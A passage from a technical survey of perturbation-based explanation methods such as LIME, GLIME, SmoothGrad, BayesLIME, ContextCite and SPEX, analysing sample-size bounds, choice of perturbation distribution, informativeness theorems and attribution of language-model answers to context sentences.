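| SmoothGrad | G² · log(d/δ) / ε² | Agarwal and colleagues |

Here M is the largest absolute output of f, and G is the largest length of its gradient. The other theorems for LIME and GLIME-Binomial assume outputs between 0 and 1, and the one for C-LIME assumes outputs between −1 and 1.

The formulas give sample sizes far too large for planning an experiment with masks. For d = 20, τ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for GLIME-Binomial gives about 10¹¹ samples, and the two formulas for LIME give about 10³⁵ and 10⁶⁶. With 20 features there are only about a million different masks, and running the model on all of them would give the population explanation exactly.

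The two LIME results in the GLIME paper are compatible, since any sample that meets the larger requirement also meets the smaller one. The theorem in the main text is much weaker than the version proved in the appendix. Even the appendix's version is loose, because its proof uses only the fact that each weight is at most 1, and nearly all the weights are far smaller.

Garreau and Mardaoui's result has no factor that grows like 2ᵈ. Under cosine distance, the weight never falls below exp(−1/(2τ²)), however many segments there are. At the default width this minimum is 0.0003, whereas the GLIME paper's formula gives a weight of e⁻³²⁰ to a mask that removes all 20 segments. Garreau and Mardaoui's result does include the factor exp(4/τ²), which is about 10²⁸ at the default width, and they acknowledge that their control is poor for small widths and for many segments.

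Tan and colleagues' two theorems give numbers of samples that are enough for LIME and for GLIME-Binomial to converge. They conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, but the theorems don't prove this, because LIME might need far fewer samples than its theorem gives. Proving it would require showing that LIME fails with fewer samples.

A more direct argument, based on the effective sample size, supports a weaker form of their conclusion. Without a penalty, LIME needs roughly (1 + (2p − 1)²)ᵈ times as many masks as GLIME-Binomial for the same sampling error. With a fixed penalty setting, it needs (2p)ᵈ times as many for the same shrinkage, since that is the inverse of the mean weight. Both factors grow exponentially with the number of features, d. For d = 20, they are 48 and about 2,000 at τ = 1, but 1.01 and 1.5 at τ = 5. The base in each factor is never more than 2, whereas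 the appendix's bound contains 2⁴ᵈ, or 16ᵈ.

Part of C-LIME's sample requirement comes from the method of proof. The formula for the required number of samples grows without limit as ‖x‖ approaches zero or infinity. But shifting a feature by the same amount in every sample does not change the coefficients of a regression with an intercept, so the distance of x from the origin cannot affect how fast they converge.

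A calculation like the one for masks shows how the number should behave. With Gaussian noise, the typical error in the whole list of coefficients is about (s/σ) · √(d/n), so it falls to ε when

n ≈ d · s² / (εσ)².

If f is smooth, the surrogate's errors, s, shrink in proportion to σ² as the noise level σ falls, so the number of samples needed, n, also falls in proportion to σ². This matches the bankruptcy experiment, in which less noise brought faster agreement. If x lies next to a jump in f, s does not shrink, and halving σ quadruples n.

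The number of samples SmoothGrad requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it also grows with the square of the maximum slope of f. The steep curve that caused trouble for SmoothGrad earlier, 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᵗ), has a maximum slope of 250, so it requires 62,500 times as many samples as a curve with a maximum slope of 1.

### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of samples suits some explanations better than others, because the number needed depends on how well the surrogate fits and on how close together the coefficients are. Suppose the population coefficients of two segments differ by Δ. With fair-coin masks, equal weights and roughly independent errors, the estimated difference exceeds twice its standard error, approximately, once

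n ≈ 31 · s² / Δ².

For a surrogate whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this means 3,100 masks when the coefficients differ by 0.01 and 310,000 when they differ by 0.001. The lower places in a top-20 list, where many segments have similar small coefficients, are therefore likely to keep changing between runs even when there are enough masks to keep the first few places stable.

S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, adjusts the number of perturbations as it selects features. It adds features one at a time along a path like the lasso path, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the surrogate's remaining errors. At each step, it uses a statistical test to check whether the leading feature is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If the lead is too small, S-LIME draws more perturbations and tests again.

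Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this stabilises the explanations but substantially increases computing time. The formula above explains the increase, since halving the difference between two features quadruples the number of samples needed. When two features are equally important, as in z₂z₃z₄, no number of samples is enough, so the procedure needs an upper limit. Reporting a tie would then be more accurate than ranking one feature above the other.

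BayesLIME, a separate method from BayLIME developed by Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju, gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability under a Bayesian regression model. It also estimates how many more perturbations would narrow the interval to a width the user chooses. For fair-coin masks with equal weights and little influence from the prior, a 95% interval of ±r requires about 15s²/r² masks. With s = 0.1, an interval of ±0.01 requires about 1,500 masks.

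An interval also lets the user see which differences in a ranking are meaningful. Two segments with coefficients of 0.12 ± 0.01 and 0.11 ± 0.01 may easily swap places in a second run, but a swap is very unlikely if the coefficients are 0.12 ± 0.01 and 0.03 ± 0.01.

LIME's weights can make such intervals far too narrow. The usual formula for standard errors in a weighted regression assumes that a sample with a small weight has a large random error, but LIME gives a mask a small weight because it is far from x. The formula therefore counts all n masks as fully informative, whatever their weights. With d = 20 and τ = 1, only one mask in 48 is, so the formula understates the standard error by a factor of about seven. A Bayesian interval that treats the weights the same way has the same fault. With the package's default image weights, the standard error is understated by only a few percent.

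A user can estimate the standard error of each coefficient without the formula by running LIME ten times with different seeds and the same segments, then measuring the coefficient's spread over the runs. This works for any weights. Averaging the ten explanations also reduces the random error by a factor of about three, nearly as much as fitting one large regression to all the masks. The large regression is better when the penalty matters, because the penalty shrinks coefficients more in small samples and averaging does not remove that shrinkage.

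Fixing the random seed also makes repeated explanations identical, as does DLIME, which replaces random perturbations with a fixed set of training examples. But a repeatable explanation can still be far from the population explanation. Fixing the seed leaves the chance error just as large, and the user can no longer see it by running LIME again.

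## How should the perturbation distribution be chosen?

More samples bring an explanation closer to its population value, but the perturbation distribution determines that value. Choosing a distribution therefore means choosing which question about the model to answer. Suppose a model predicts a stroke risk of 0.3 for patients whose blood pressure is above 140 and 0.1 for everyone else, and one patient has a pressure of 150. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, the coefficient for blood pressure is almost 0, because a change of a few points would not alter the prediction. With masks that replace the patient's pressure with an average value of 120, the coefficient is 0.2, because the replacement lowers the predicted risk by that much. Both coefficients are correct, but the first is useful to a patient who wonders whether a small reduction would help, and the second to one who wonders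 why their risk is above average.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no surrogate is accurate in every neighbourhood unless f itself has the surrogate's form. Each surrogate has a largest loss over all inputs, and the gap between f and the class of surrogates is the smallest value of that largest loss across the class. They show that if a surrogate fits f closely in one neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least the gap.

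The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood by drawing perturbations uniformly from the straight line between x and a, the input where the surrogate's loss is largest. The largest loss on this line is therefore the surrogate's worst loss over all inputs. This is at least the gap, because no surrogate in the class has a worst loss below it.

The point a may be far from x. For example, let f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for t between −6 and 6, and let x = 0. The gradient gives the surrogate 0.5 + 0.25t, which is off by at most 0.003 within a distance of 0.5 from x. The best straight line over the whole range is off by up to 0.16, so the theorem guarantees that the surrogate has an error of at least 0.16 somewhere. Its error first reaches that size near t = 2.3, where the model's output has risen from 0.5 to 0.91, so it does not affect a user who only wants to know about small changes from x.

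The theorem also concerns the largest loss in a neighbourhood, whereas the regression minimises the average loss. If f has one narrow spike, a surrogate can miss it completely and still have a tiny average loss along the line leading to the spike. Han and colleagues add that the result also holds for discrete inputs. For these, the line would pass through impossible inputs, such as a text in which a word is half present, but the proof works if the distribution includes only the points x and a.

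For a nonlinear model, two neighbourhoods that a user might care about usually have different explanations. This follows from the formula for the population explanation, not from the theorem, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

### Why each method wins its own test

To illustrate the theorem, Han and colleagues used each explanation to rank the features of 100 test inputs. They then altered the k highest-ranked or k lowest-ranked features and measured how much the model's output changed. If an explanation is good, altering the highest-ranked features should change the output a lot, and altering the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added. Han and colleagues report the same pattern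 across both datasets and all their models.

Even a linear model with slopes wⱼ produces this pattern. Setting feature j to zero changes the output by |wⱼxⱼ|, while adding noise changes it by 0.80σ|wⱼ| on average. Ranking features by their contributions is therefore best for the zeroing test, and ranking them by their slopes is best for the noise test. In the earlier house-price example, area matters most when the test sets features to zero, and the number of rooms matters most when it adds equal noise to both.

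The pattern also appeared for linear regression, where the gap is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiment therefore demonstrates the difference between slopes and contributions more than the theorem. Even so, a benchmark built on one kind of perturbation favours explanations that use the same kind.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing the perturbation by the type of data, with additive noise for continuous features and masks for binary ones. For discrete features with several values, such as a count, they recommend designing a new method, because none of the eight methods they study perturbs such features properly. The type of data rules out some perturbations, since adding 0.3 to a number of children makes no sense, but it cannot settle the choice alone. For example, comparing a patient's blood pressure with the average is sensible even though blood pressure is continuous.

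### How far Gaussian noise reaches

Tan and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise with the same standard deviation σ. To score an explanation, they sampled points within a radius ε of x and computed

local fidelity = 1 / (1 + mean squared error).

A perfect surrogate scores 1. Typical errors of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.99 and 0.92, so small differences in the score can matter.

Fidelity peaked at radii larger than σ. This is not very surprising, because σ is the typical change in one feature, while the radius measures the change in all of them together. The squared length of Gaussian noise in d features averages dσ², so its typical length is about σ√d. With 72 features this is 8.5σ. About 95% of samples then lie between 7.1σ and 9.9σ from x, and practically none lie within σ. To study a model's behaviour within radius r, a reasonable starting point is therefore σ near r/√d.

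Fidelity can be highest at exactly this distance, for example when f(z) is the squared distance between z and x. By symmetry, the surrogate is then a constant equal to the average output, dσ². The model's output equals dσ² at distance σ√d, so the surrogate is exactly right there and wrong both closer to x and further away. Nearly all the points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface, so if Tan and colleagues sampled the ball uniformly, their score for radius ε mostly measures the fit at distance ε.

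Tan and colleagues repeated the test with two other measures of distance. The peak moved outwards when they summed the absolute changes in all the features, and inwards when they used only the largest change. They attribute this to the different sizes of the neighbourhoods. With 72 features, the typical length of the noise follows the same order, at 57σ for the sum, 8.5σ for Euclidean distance and 2.6σ for the largest change.

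A missing intercept may also move the peak to a larger radius. The published score compares f(z) with wᵀz, where z is mean-zero noise. As the radius shrinks, wᵀz approaches 0 whatever the model's output. If f(x) is 0.9, even the exact gradient would score only 0.55 at a very small radius. Adding an intercept would remove this problem.

Laplace noise usually gave the highest fidelity on ImageNet classifiers, although Gaussian noise sometimes did better at larger radii. Laplace, Gaussian and uniform samples have the same typical length, so better locality is unlikely to explain the difference. The distributions differ in how they spread the change across features. A Laplace sample changes a few features a lot and most of them very little, while uniform noise never changes any feature by more than 1.7σ. The better choice depends on the model, so these results do not show that Laplace noise is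 best in general.

### Comparing methods by R² and by human ratings

Tan and colleagues also compared methods by R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains. With 2,048 samples per image, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and every GLIME variant scored higher. But they scored each method on its own perturbations, so a method can score higher if its neighbourhood is easier to fit.

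For f(t) = t² at x = 1, the regression slope under Gaussian noise is 2 at every noise level, but R² is 2/(2 + σ²), which falls from 0.97 at σ = 0.25 to 0.07 at σ = 5. R² therefore measures how close to linear the model is over the sampled region. A low value is still a useful warning that a linear surrogate misses most of the variation in the model's output there.

Comparing LIME with GLIME-Binomial is fairer because both methods represent the same neighbourhood. LIME's near-zero score agrees with the earlier calculation that its penalty removes almost all of the effect at small widths. But R² is meaningless when GLIME-Binomial samples only copies of the original image, because the outputs then have no variance to explain.

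Scoring LIME and GLIME-Gauss on the same test set would be better, but a mask coefficient does not predict what happens when noise changes the pixels inside a segment. The user would first have to give both surrogates the same inputs, as Han and colleagues require.

In a separate study, Tan and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two parts. In one part the classifier was right, and participants rated how well each explanation matched their own understanding of the image. In the other part it was wrong, and they rated how much each explanation helped them see why.

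| Classifier's prediction | LIME | GLIME | Images on which GLIME scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96 | 3.37 | 7 of 10 |
| Incorrect | 2.33 | 3.42 | 10 of 10 |

The gap on incorrect predictions is large and consistent, which suggests that people found GLIME's explanations more helpful. Neither part tested whether the explanations were true. A method that always highlighted the main object, without running the classifier, could match people's understanding very well. Participants who felt they understood a mistake may also have been wrong about its cause. The earlier study by Yeh and colleagues had a firmer basis because they could check participants' answers.

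### What replaces a missing feature

Tan and colleagues object that masks are neither local nor balanced around x. Every rebuilt image lies between x and the reference image, so no samples fall on the opposite side of x. On ImageNet they found that LIME's samples typically lie about 0.7‖x‖ from x. Setting removed segments to zero would produce this distance, because removing a random half of the segments removes half of ‖x‖² on average, and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Filling a segment with its average colour moves the image less.

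The reference value can reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model's output rises linearly by 1 as a pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), and the pixel's value is 0.9. The coefficient is 0.9 with a black reference and −0.1 with a white one, so the same pixel supports the prediction in the first case and opposes it in the second.

Tan and colleagues explained the same images with six references: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the segment's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index between the explanations stayed below 0.7, including for the single most important segment. Part of this disagreement comes from the random seed, because LIME explanations with one fixed reference also differ between seeds, and in some of the paper's settings they differ by more than this. Subtracting the disagreement between seeds would show how much the reference contributes.

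Adding noise to x requires no reference value, but GLIME-Binomial still needs one. Tan and colleagues mention a related method, Expected Gradients, which averages results over many real inputs used as references. For a linear model, this compares x with the average input. It avoids an arbitrary reference colour, but a user who wants a different comparison still has to choose the reference.

### Making perturbations realistic

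A model can behave differently on artificial perturbations than on real data, so an explanation fitted to them may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) shows that grey masking can skew a classifier's predictions. The study ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 perturbations each and counted the classifier's top labels. A few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", dominated the 100,000 results. The study's alternative, LIME-G, uses an inpainting network to fill removed segments with plausible content. The top labels for LIME-G's images were spread almost evenly over the classes.

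An even spread of labels does not prove that an explanation is better, because the 200 photographs showed different things and their labels would also be spread out if most of the inpainted images kept their original labels. In another test, the study explained 1,000 images once with 50 segments and once with 150. Each image's two heat maps agreed much better with LIME-G than with LIME, by roughly 200% on two of the three measures of similarity. LIME-G is therefore less sensitive to the number of segments, which is an arbitrary setting, but this agreement does not establish accuracy either.

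*Inpainting Insights* (2026) updates this approach with a newer inpainting network, LaMa, and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. It also lets the user enlarge the masked area before inpainting, which could matter because a thin rim of leftover pixels may be enough for the network to paint the removed object back in.

Text has a similar problem. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" when LIME deletes two words. The proposed method instead has a language model write fluent alternatives that change only the feature under test. The coefficient then measures a word's effect relative to its replacements, so it depends on whether the language model replaces "bad" with, for example, "awful" or "good".

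Another way to get realistic perturbations is to use real data. DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, clusters the training data and fits a linear model to the points in x's cluster. But if x lies at the edge of its cluster, the surrogate mainly describes the middle of the cluster. Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation. They also report that DLIME uses no regulariser, so a small cluster may give no unique explanation.

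ALIME uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it. A sample gets less weight the further its code is from the code of x, so "near" means similar in the ways the autoencoder has learned. Tan and colleagues describe ALIME's samples as noisy copies of x in one passage and as the nearest training points in another. This matters because only the training points are sure to be realistic.

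Other variants choose samples by their usefulness. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME and GLIME never use earlier outputs to decide what to sample next. It contrasts them with US-LIME, which selects samples close to both x and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists a similar method, LS-LIME, which concentrates on the relevant part of the boundary rather than on the prediction itself. These samples suit a user who wants to know what would change the decision, but the distribution now depends on f, so the explanation of a sum of models is no longer the sum of their explanations.

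*ABLE* (2025) presents the LIME variants GLIME, US-LIME and CALIME as attempts to improve explanations through better sampling. But unless the user corrects for the selection with weights, a new sampling rule also changes the population explanation, so better scores do not show that the new method has estimated the old coefficients more accurately.

### Correlated features

Realistic perturbations preserve the correlations between features, which makes it harder to tell which feature the model uses. Suppose two features are always equal in real data. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give identical outputs on every real input, so no regression on real data can distinguish them. Masking can distinguish them, but only by creating inputs where the two features differ, which never happens in real data.

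If two features have a strong but imperfect correlation ρ, a regression on real data can separate their effects. But for a nonlinear model, the surrogate's errors make the coefficients uncertain, and the correlation multiplies their variance by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 for ρ = 0.9 and about 50 for ρ = 0.99. A regression on a small cluster of training points can therefore give very unreliable coefficients for features that usually change together.

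Filling in missing features with a generative model causes a different error, which more samples do not reduce. Suppose f = x₁, the input is (1, 1), and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If feature 1 is missing, a good generative model fills it in with about 0.9 when feature 2 is present and with 0 when feature 2 is also missing.

| Features kept | Output with average fill | Output with generative fill |
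|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Coefficients of 1 and 2 (fair coins)** | **1 and 0** | **0.55 and 0.45** |

With the generative fill, feature 2 gets almost as large a coefficient as feature 1, although the model does not use it. The coefficient measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the model's output, which can be useful but does not show which features the model relies on. If a lending model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two are correlated, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses ethnicity. The opposite mistake can happen with images. If an inpainting network can restore a car's missing wheel from the rest of the car, the wheel gets a small coefficient even if the classifier depends on it.

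### When a local fit carries over to new inputs

A surrogate can fit its own sample well and still predict new points badly. This is a problem for methods such as DLIME that reuse one limited dataset for every explanation. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, note that it is not a fundamental problem for methods that sample fresh Gaussian noise, since the user can always draw more samples and run the model on them.

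Their measure of quality starts from a real input u and picks a nearby point s at random. It then tests how well the explanation fitted at s predicts the model's output at u:

E[ ( f(u) − gₛ(u) )² ].

They call this mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, although it is an error, so smaller values are better. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity tests a real input's explanation on perturbed inputs. The mirrored version always tests on real inputs, so fitting the model's behaviour on unrealistic noise does not improve the score. For Gaussian neighbourhoods, minimising the mirrored error on a sample amounts to a LIME regression that uses the data as perturbations and a Gaussian weight function.

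Their theorem bounds this error on new data by the error on the m available inputs plus a term proportional to ρ·R·ln m. R measures how flexible the surrogates are, and for linear surrogates it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The other factor is

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(s)² ) ds,

where pᵢ is the density of the neighbourhood around input i. It equals 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m if none of them overlap.

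In one example, each neighbourhood is wide enough to contain mᵏ of the m inputs, so ρ is √(m¹⁻ᵏ) and the product ρ·R is about 1/√(mᵏ). With 10,000 inputs and 100 in each neighbourhood, the product is about 0.1. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of inputs in a neighbourhood, not in the whole dataset. Narrow neighbourhoods make f easier to fit but leave too few inputs to fit it with.

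Li, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this with neural networks on several standard regression datasets. The difference between the errors on fitted and new data usually shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on the fitted data rose steadily with width, but the error on new data fell over part of the range, so the narrowest neighbourhood was not the best. On some datasets they found widths at which ρ grew only like m⁰·² and the error stayed low.

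The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so it does not cover any single LIME explanation. It also requires the user to fix the model and the neighbourhoods using separate data. For images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, which makes the bound useless.

### What an explanation reveals about the model

An accurate explanation might still add little to what the user knows. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define when an explanation is informative. Suppose the user knows only that f belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees of depth three. The prediction f(x) rules out every function in the class with a different output at x. The explanation then rules out the remaining functions that have a different explanation at x. It is informative if the functions left are less flexible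 than those left after the prediction alone.

The measure of flexibility here is Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one picks n random inputs, gives each a random label of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity of the class is this best agreement, averaged over many such draws. A class whose functions can behave in almost any way can fit any labels, so its complexity is high.

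For gradients, the answer depends on what the user already knows:

| What the user knows about f | Is the gradient at x informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| It is differentiable and stays within ε of such a linear function | No |
| It is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| It is a polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
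| It is a polynomial of limited degree, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Its gradient has limited size and changes at a limited rate | Yes |

The negative results mostly rest on one construction. It starts with the function that fits the random labels best and changes it only in a tiny region around x, so that its gradient at x equals the gradient of f. The random inputs almost never fall in that region, so the new function fits the labels just as well. Knowing the gradient therefore barely restricts how well a function can fit random labels. Tiny ripples are enough for this construction, so the gradient fails even for functions that are almost linear.

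Limiting how fast the gradient changes prevents the construction. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the surrogate it defines has an error of at most βr²/2 at distance r. For the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), β is 0.096, so the error within a distance of 0.5 is at most 0.012.

SHAP explanations, which are Shapley values with other data points as the reference, depend on the model's behaviour over a much wider region. Günther and colleagues show that they are still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. In an example with two features that are always equal, SHAP scores are uninformative even for a simple class of functions, because the model's outputs on inputs where the features differ can change the scores without changing any prediction on real data.

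Günther and colleagues prove their gradient results for the raw gradient and treat LIME as an approximation to it, but their construction extends to LIME with masks. The population explanation depends on at most 2ᵈ rebuilt inputs. Any differentiable function that fits the random labels can be changed in tiny regions around those inputs so that it agrees with f on all of them, and it then has the same LIME explanation as f. So LIME's coefficients are also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

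This extension also makes the definition so strict that a complete list of the model's outputs on all 2ᵈ masks would count as uninformative, although a user would learn from it exactly how the prediction changes when any set of segments is missing. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision, and reply that every practical method also probes the model away from x, so its explanations should restrict what the model can do there. The definition is most relevant to auditors, who want to draw conclusions about cases they have not tested. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods are suitable for that purpose under laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

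They suggest two remedies. The developer can vouch for a property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its gradient changes. Or the developer can guarantee that the explanation is stable, meaning that explanations for inputs within a stated radius of x differ by at most a stated multiple of the distance between the inputs. With this stability guarantee, gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

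The second remedy would not help C-LIME. For any model that outputs a probability, the noise level alone limits how fast C-LIME's coefficients can change, so guaranteeing such a limit would not rule out any of these models. A developer who offers C-LIME explanations would have to guarantee something about f itself, such as its largest deviation from the surrogate within a stated radius.

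## How is the same regression used to explain language models?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To explain this text by regression, the user needs features to remove and a number for f to output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents, called the context. They wanted to find the sentences that led the model to write its answer, which are not always the sentences that support that answer. If the model answers wrongly because it misinterprets a sentence, that sentence should get a large coefficient even though it does not support the answer.

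### Deleting sentences from the context

ContextCite flips a fair coin for each sentence in the context, deletes the sentences that come up 0 and joins the others into a shorter context. It then runs the model on this context with the same question and records the probability p that the model now assigns to the original answer, without generating a new one. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The regression's target is the log-odds of p.

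In the general objective, P is therefore the distribution of masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, h deletes the other sentences, π is 1 for every mask, ℓ is the squared error in the log-odds, and R is the lasso penalty. The surrogate has a free intercept. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the method as LIME with equal weights. With these masks and weights, and without the penalty, the population explanation is each sentence's Banzhaf value. If the masks enter the regression as zeros and ones, their lasso setting of 0.01 moves each coefficient towards zero by only 0.04.

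Long answers give another reason to use log-odds with a linear surrogate. When an answer is long, its probability p is small, so its log-odds almost equal log p. For 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, p is 0.012 and the log-odds differ from log p by 0.01. Log p is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so if two sentences affect different tokens, their effects on log p add up.

For example, suppose a model writes "The museum opened in 1962 and owns 300 paintings" from a context of four sentences:

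1. The museum opened in 1962.
2. It stands beside the harbour.
3. Its collection contains 300 paintings.
4. Entry is free on Sundays.

Eight masks might give these outputs:

| Sentences kept | Log-odds of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1, 2 | −4.1 | 0.016 |
| 1, 4 | −4.2 | 0.015 |
| 2, 3 | −4.9 | 0.007 |
| 3, 4 | −4.9 | 0.007 |
| 2, 4 | −10.2 | 0.00004 |
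| None | −9.8 | 0.00006 |

In this balanced sample, each least-squares coefficient is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. This gives 5.9 for sentence 1, 0.025 for sentence 2, 5.1 for sentence 3 and −0.025 for sentence 4. The lasso sets the two small coefficients to zero and leaves 5.8 and 5.1. With an intercept of −10.0, the surrogate predicts log-odds of about 0.95 for the full context, or a probability of 0.72.

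On the probability scale, the same data look like an interaction, because the answer is likely only when sentences 1 and 3 are both present. A linear fit to the probabilities predicts −0.20 for the empty context. Whether a linear surrogate is adequate therefore depends on both the model and the output scale.

### How well 32 calls work

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 or 256 calls to the model per answer. One of their examples uses only 32 masks for 98 sentences, whereas least squares would need at least 99. The lasso can still give a useful explanation if only a few sentences matter. In theory, the number of masks needed grows linearly with the number of relevant sentences but only logarithmically with the total number. The same calls can also be used to explain any other statement in the answer, because each one gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

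The quality of the explanations was measured in two ways. The first is the drop in the answer's log-probability when the k sentences with the highest coefficients are deleted. The second is the rank correlation, across new random masks, between the summed coefficients of the kept sentences and the actual probabilities. The tests used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets.

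With 32 model calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Deleting one sentence at a time finds the best single sentence by definition, but it needs a call for every sentence, and contexts in one of the datasets averaged 166 sentences. Both evaluation measures are based on deletions, so they favour methods fitted to deletions.

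ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few model calls. One likely reason is that KernelSHAP favours masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. A mask that removes one sentence tests only that sentence, while a mask that keeps each sentence with probability one half helps estimate the effect of every sentence.

Another experiment tested whether ContextCite could find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the context. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the attack. The model also refused without the attack, so the explanation was probably right.

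### When two sentences matter only together

Suppose the context contains "A fire closed the museum in 1987" and "It reopened in 1991", and the model answers that the museum was closed for four years. The answer may need both sentences. In other cases, two sentences may contribute separately or repeat the same fact. With fair-coin masks and no penalty, a linear surrogate can give the same coefficients in all three cases:

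| Role of the two sentences | Log-odds with both, one or neither | Coefficients | Fall after deleting one | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 3, −3, −3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Their effects add up | 3, 0, −3 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 3, 3, −3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.67 |

The coefficients are averages over random masks, so they don't measure the effect of deleting one sentence from the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few masks to check the fit, and expect problems when many sentences contain the same information. If any one of five sentences were enough in the last row, each would get a coefficient of only 0.38.

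A surrogate with an interaction term can separate these cases. It helps to replace each mask entry by a sign s, which is 1 for a kept sentence and −1 for a deleted one. The log-odds are then

- −1.5 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ + 1.5s₁s₂ if both sentences are needed
- 1.5 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ − 1.5s₁s₂ if either is enough.

The sign of the product term's coefficient shows whether the sentences work together or replace each other. With fair coin flips, different products of signs are uncorrelated, so adding a product term leaves the other coefficients unchanged, unlike in Hammer and Holzman's quadratic surrogate.

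The difficulty is the number of possible terms. With 100 features, there are about 79 million products of up to five signs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few have large coefficients, and choose the masks so that these can be found without trying every product:

1. SPEX runs the model on a structured family of masks, 256 in the main experiments. A Fourier transform turns the outputs into 256 sums, each of which combines the coefficients of a different group of products. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one.
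2. It runs the family again after flipping a chosen set of features in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its product contains an odd number of the flipped features. Over many such flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the product.
3. It takes the flips from an error-correcting code, which makes the pattern readable even when small coefficients add noise. It then subtracts each product it has found and searches again.

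SPEX repeats this with three independent families. The total ranges from 16,128 calls for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 features.

Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new fair-coin masks per input. The features were words in film reviews and in DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, and sentences in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The average R² values include:

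| Input | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant equal to the average output. This is a less serious problem for SHAP than it appears, because Shapley values do not minimise the error on fair-coin masks. The Banzhaf fit does minimise it among linear surrogates, so comparing with that fit is fairer. Interactions clearly matter for short HotpotQA inputs. For the longest inputs, SPEX gains 0.10 but needs at least 27,648 calls, while ContextCite needs 32.

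On short inputs, including every product up to a fixed size works nearly as well. Including all pairs gave an R² of 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, and including products of up to four sentences gave 0.84 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs.

People had marked the sentences needed to answer HotpotQA questions, and SPEX also recovered more of these than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that these annotations only list sentences, without grouping them, while SPEX returns combinations. Matching the list therefore does not confirm that SPEX has found the right combinations.

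### Fewer calls through decision trees

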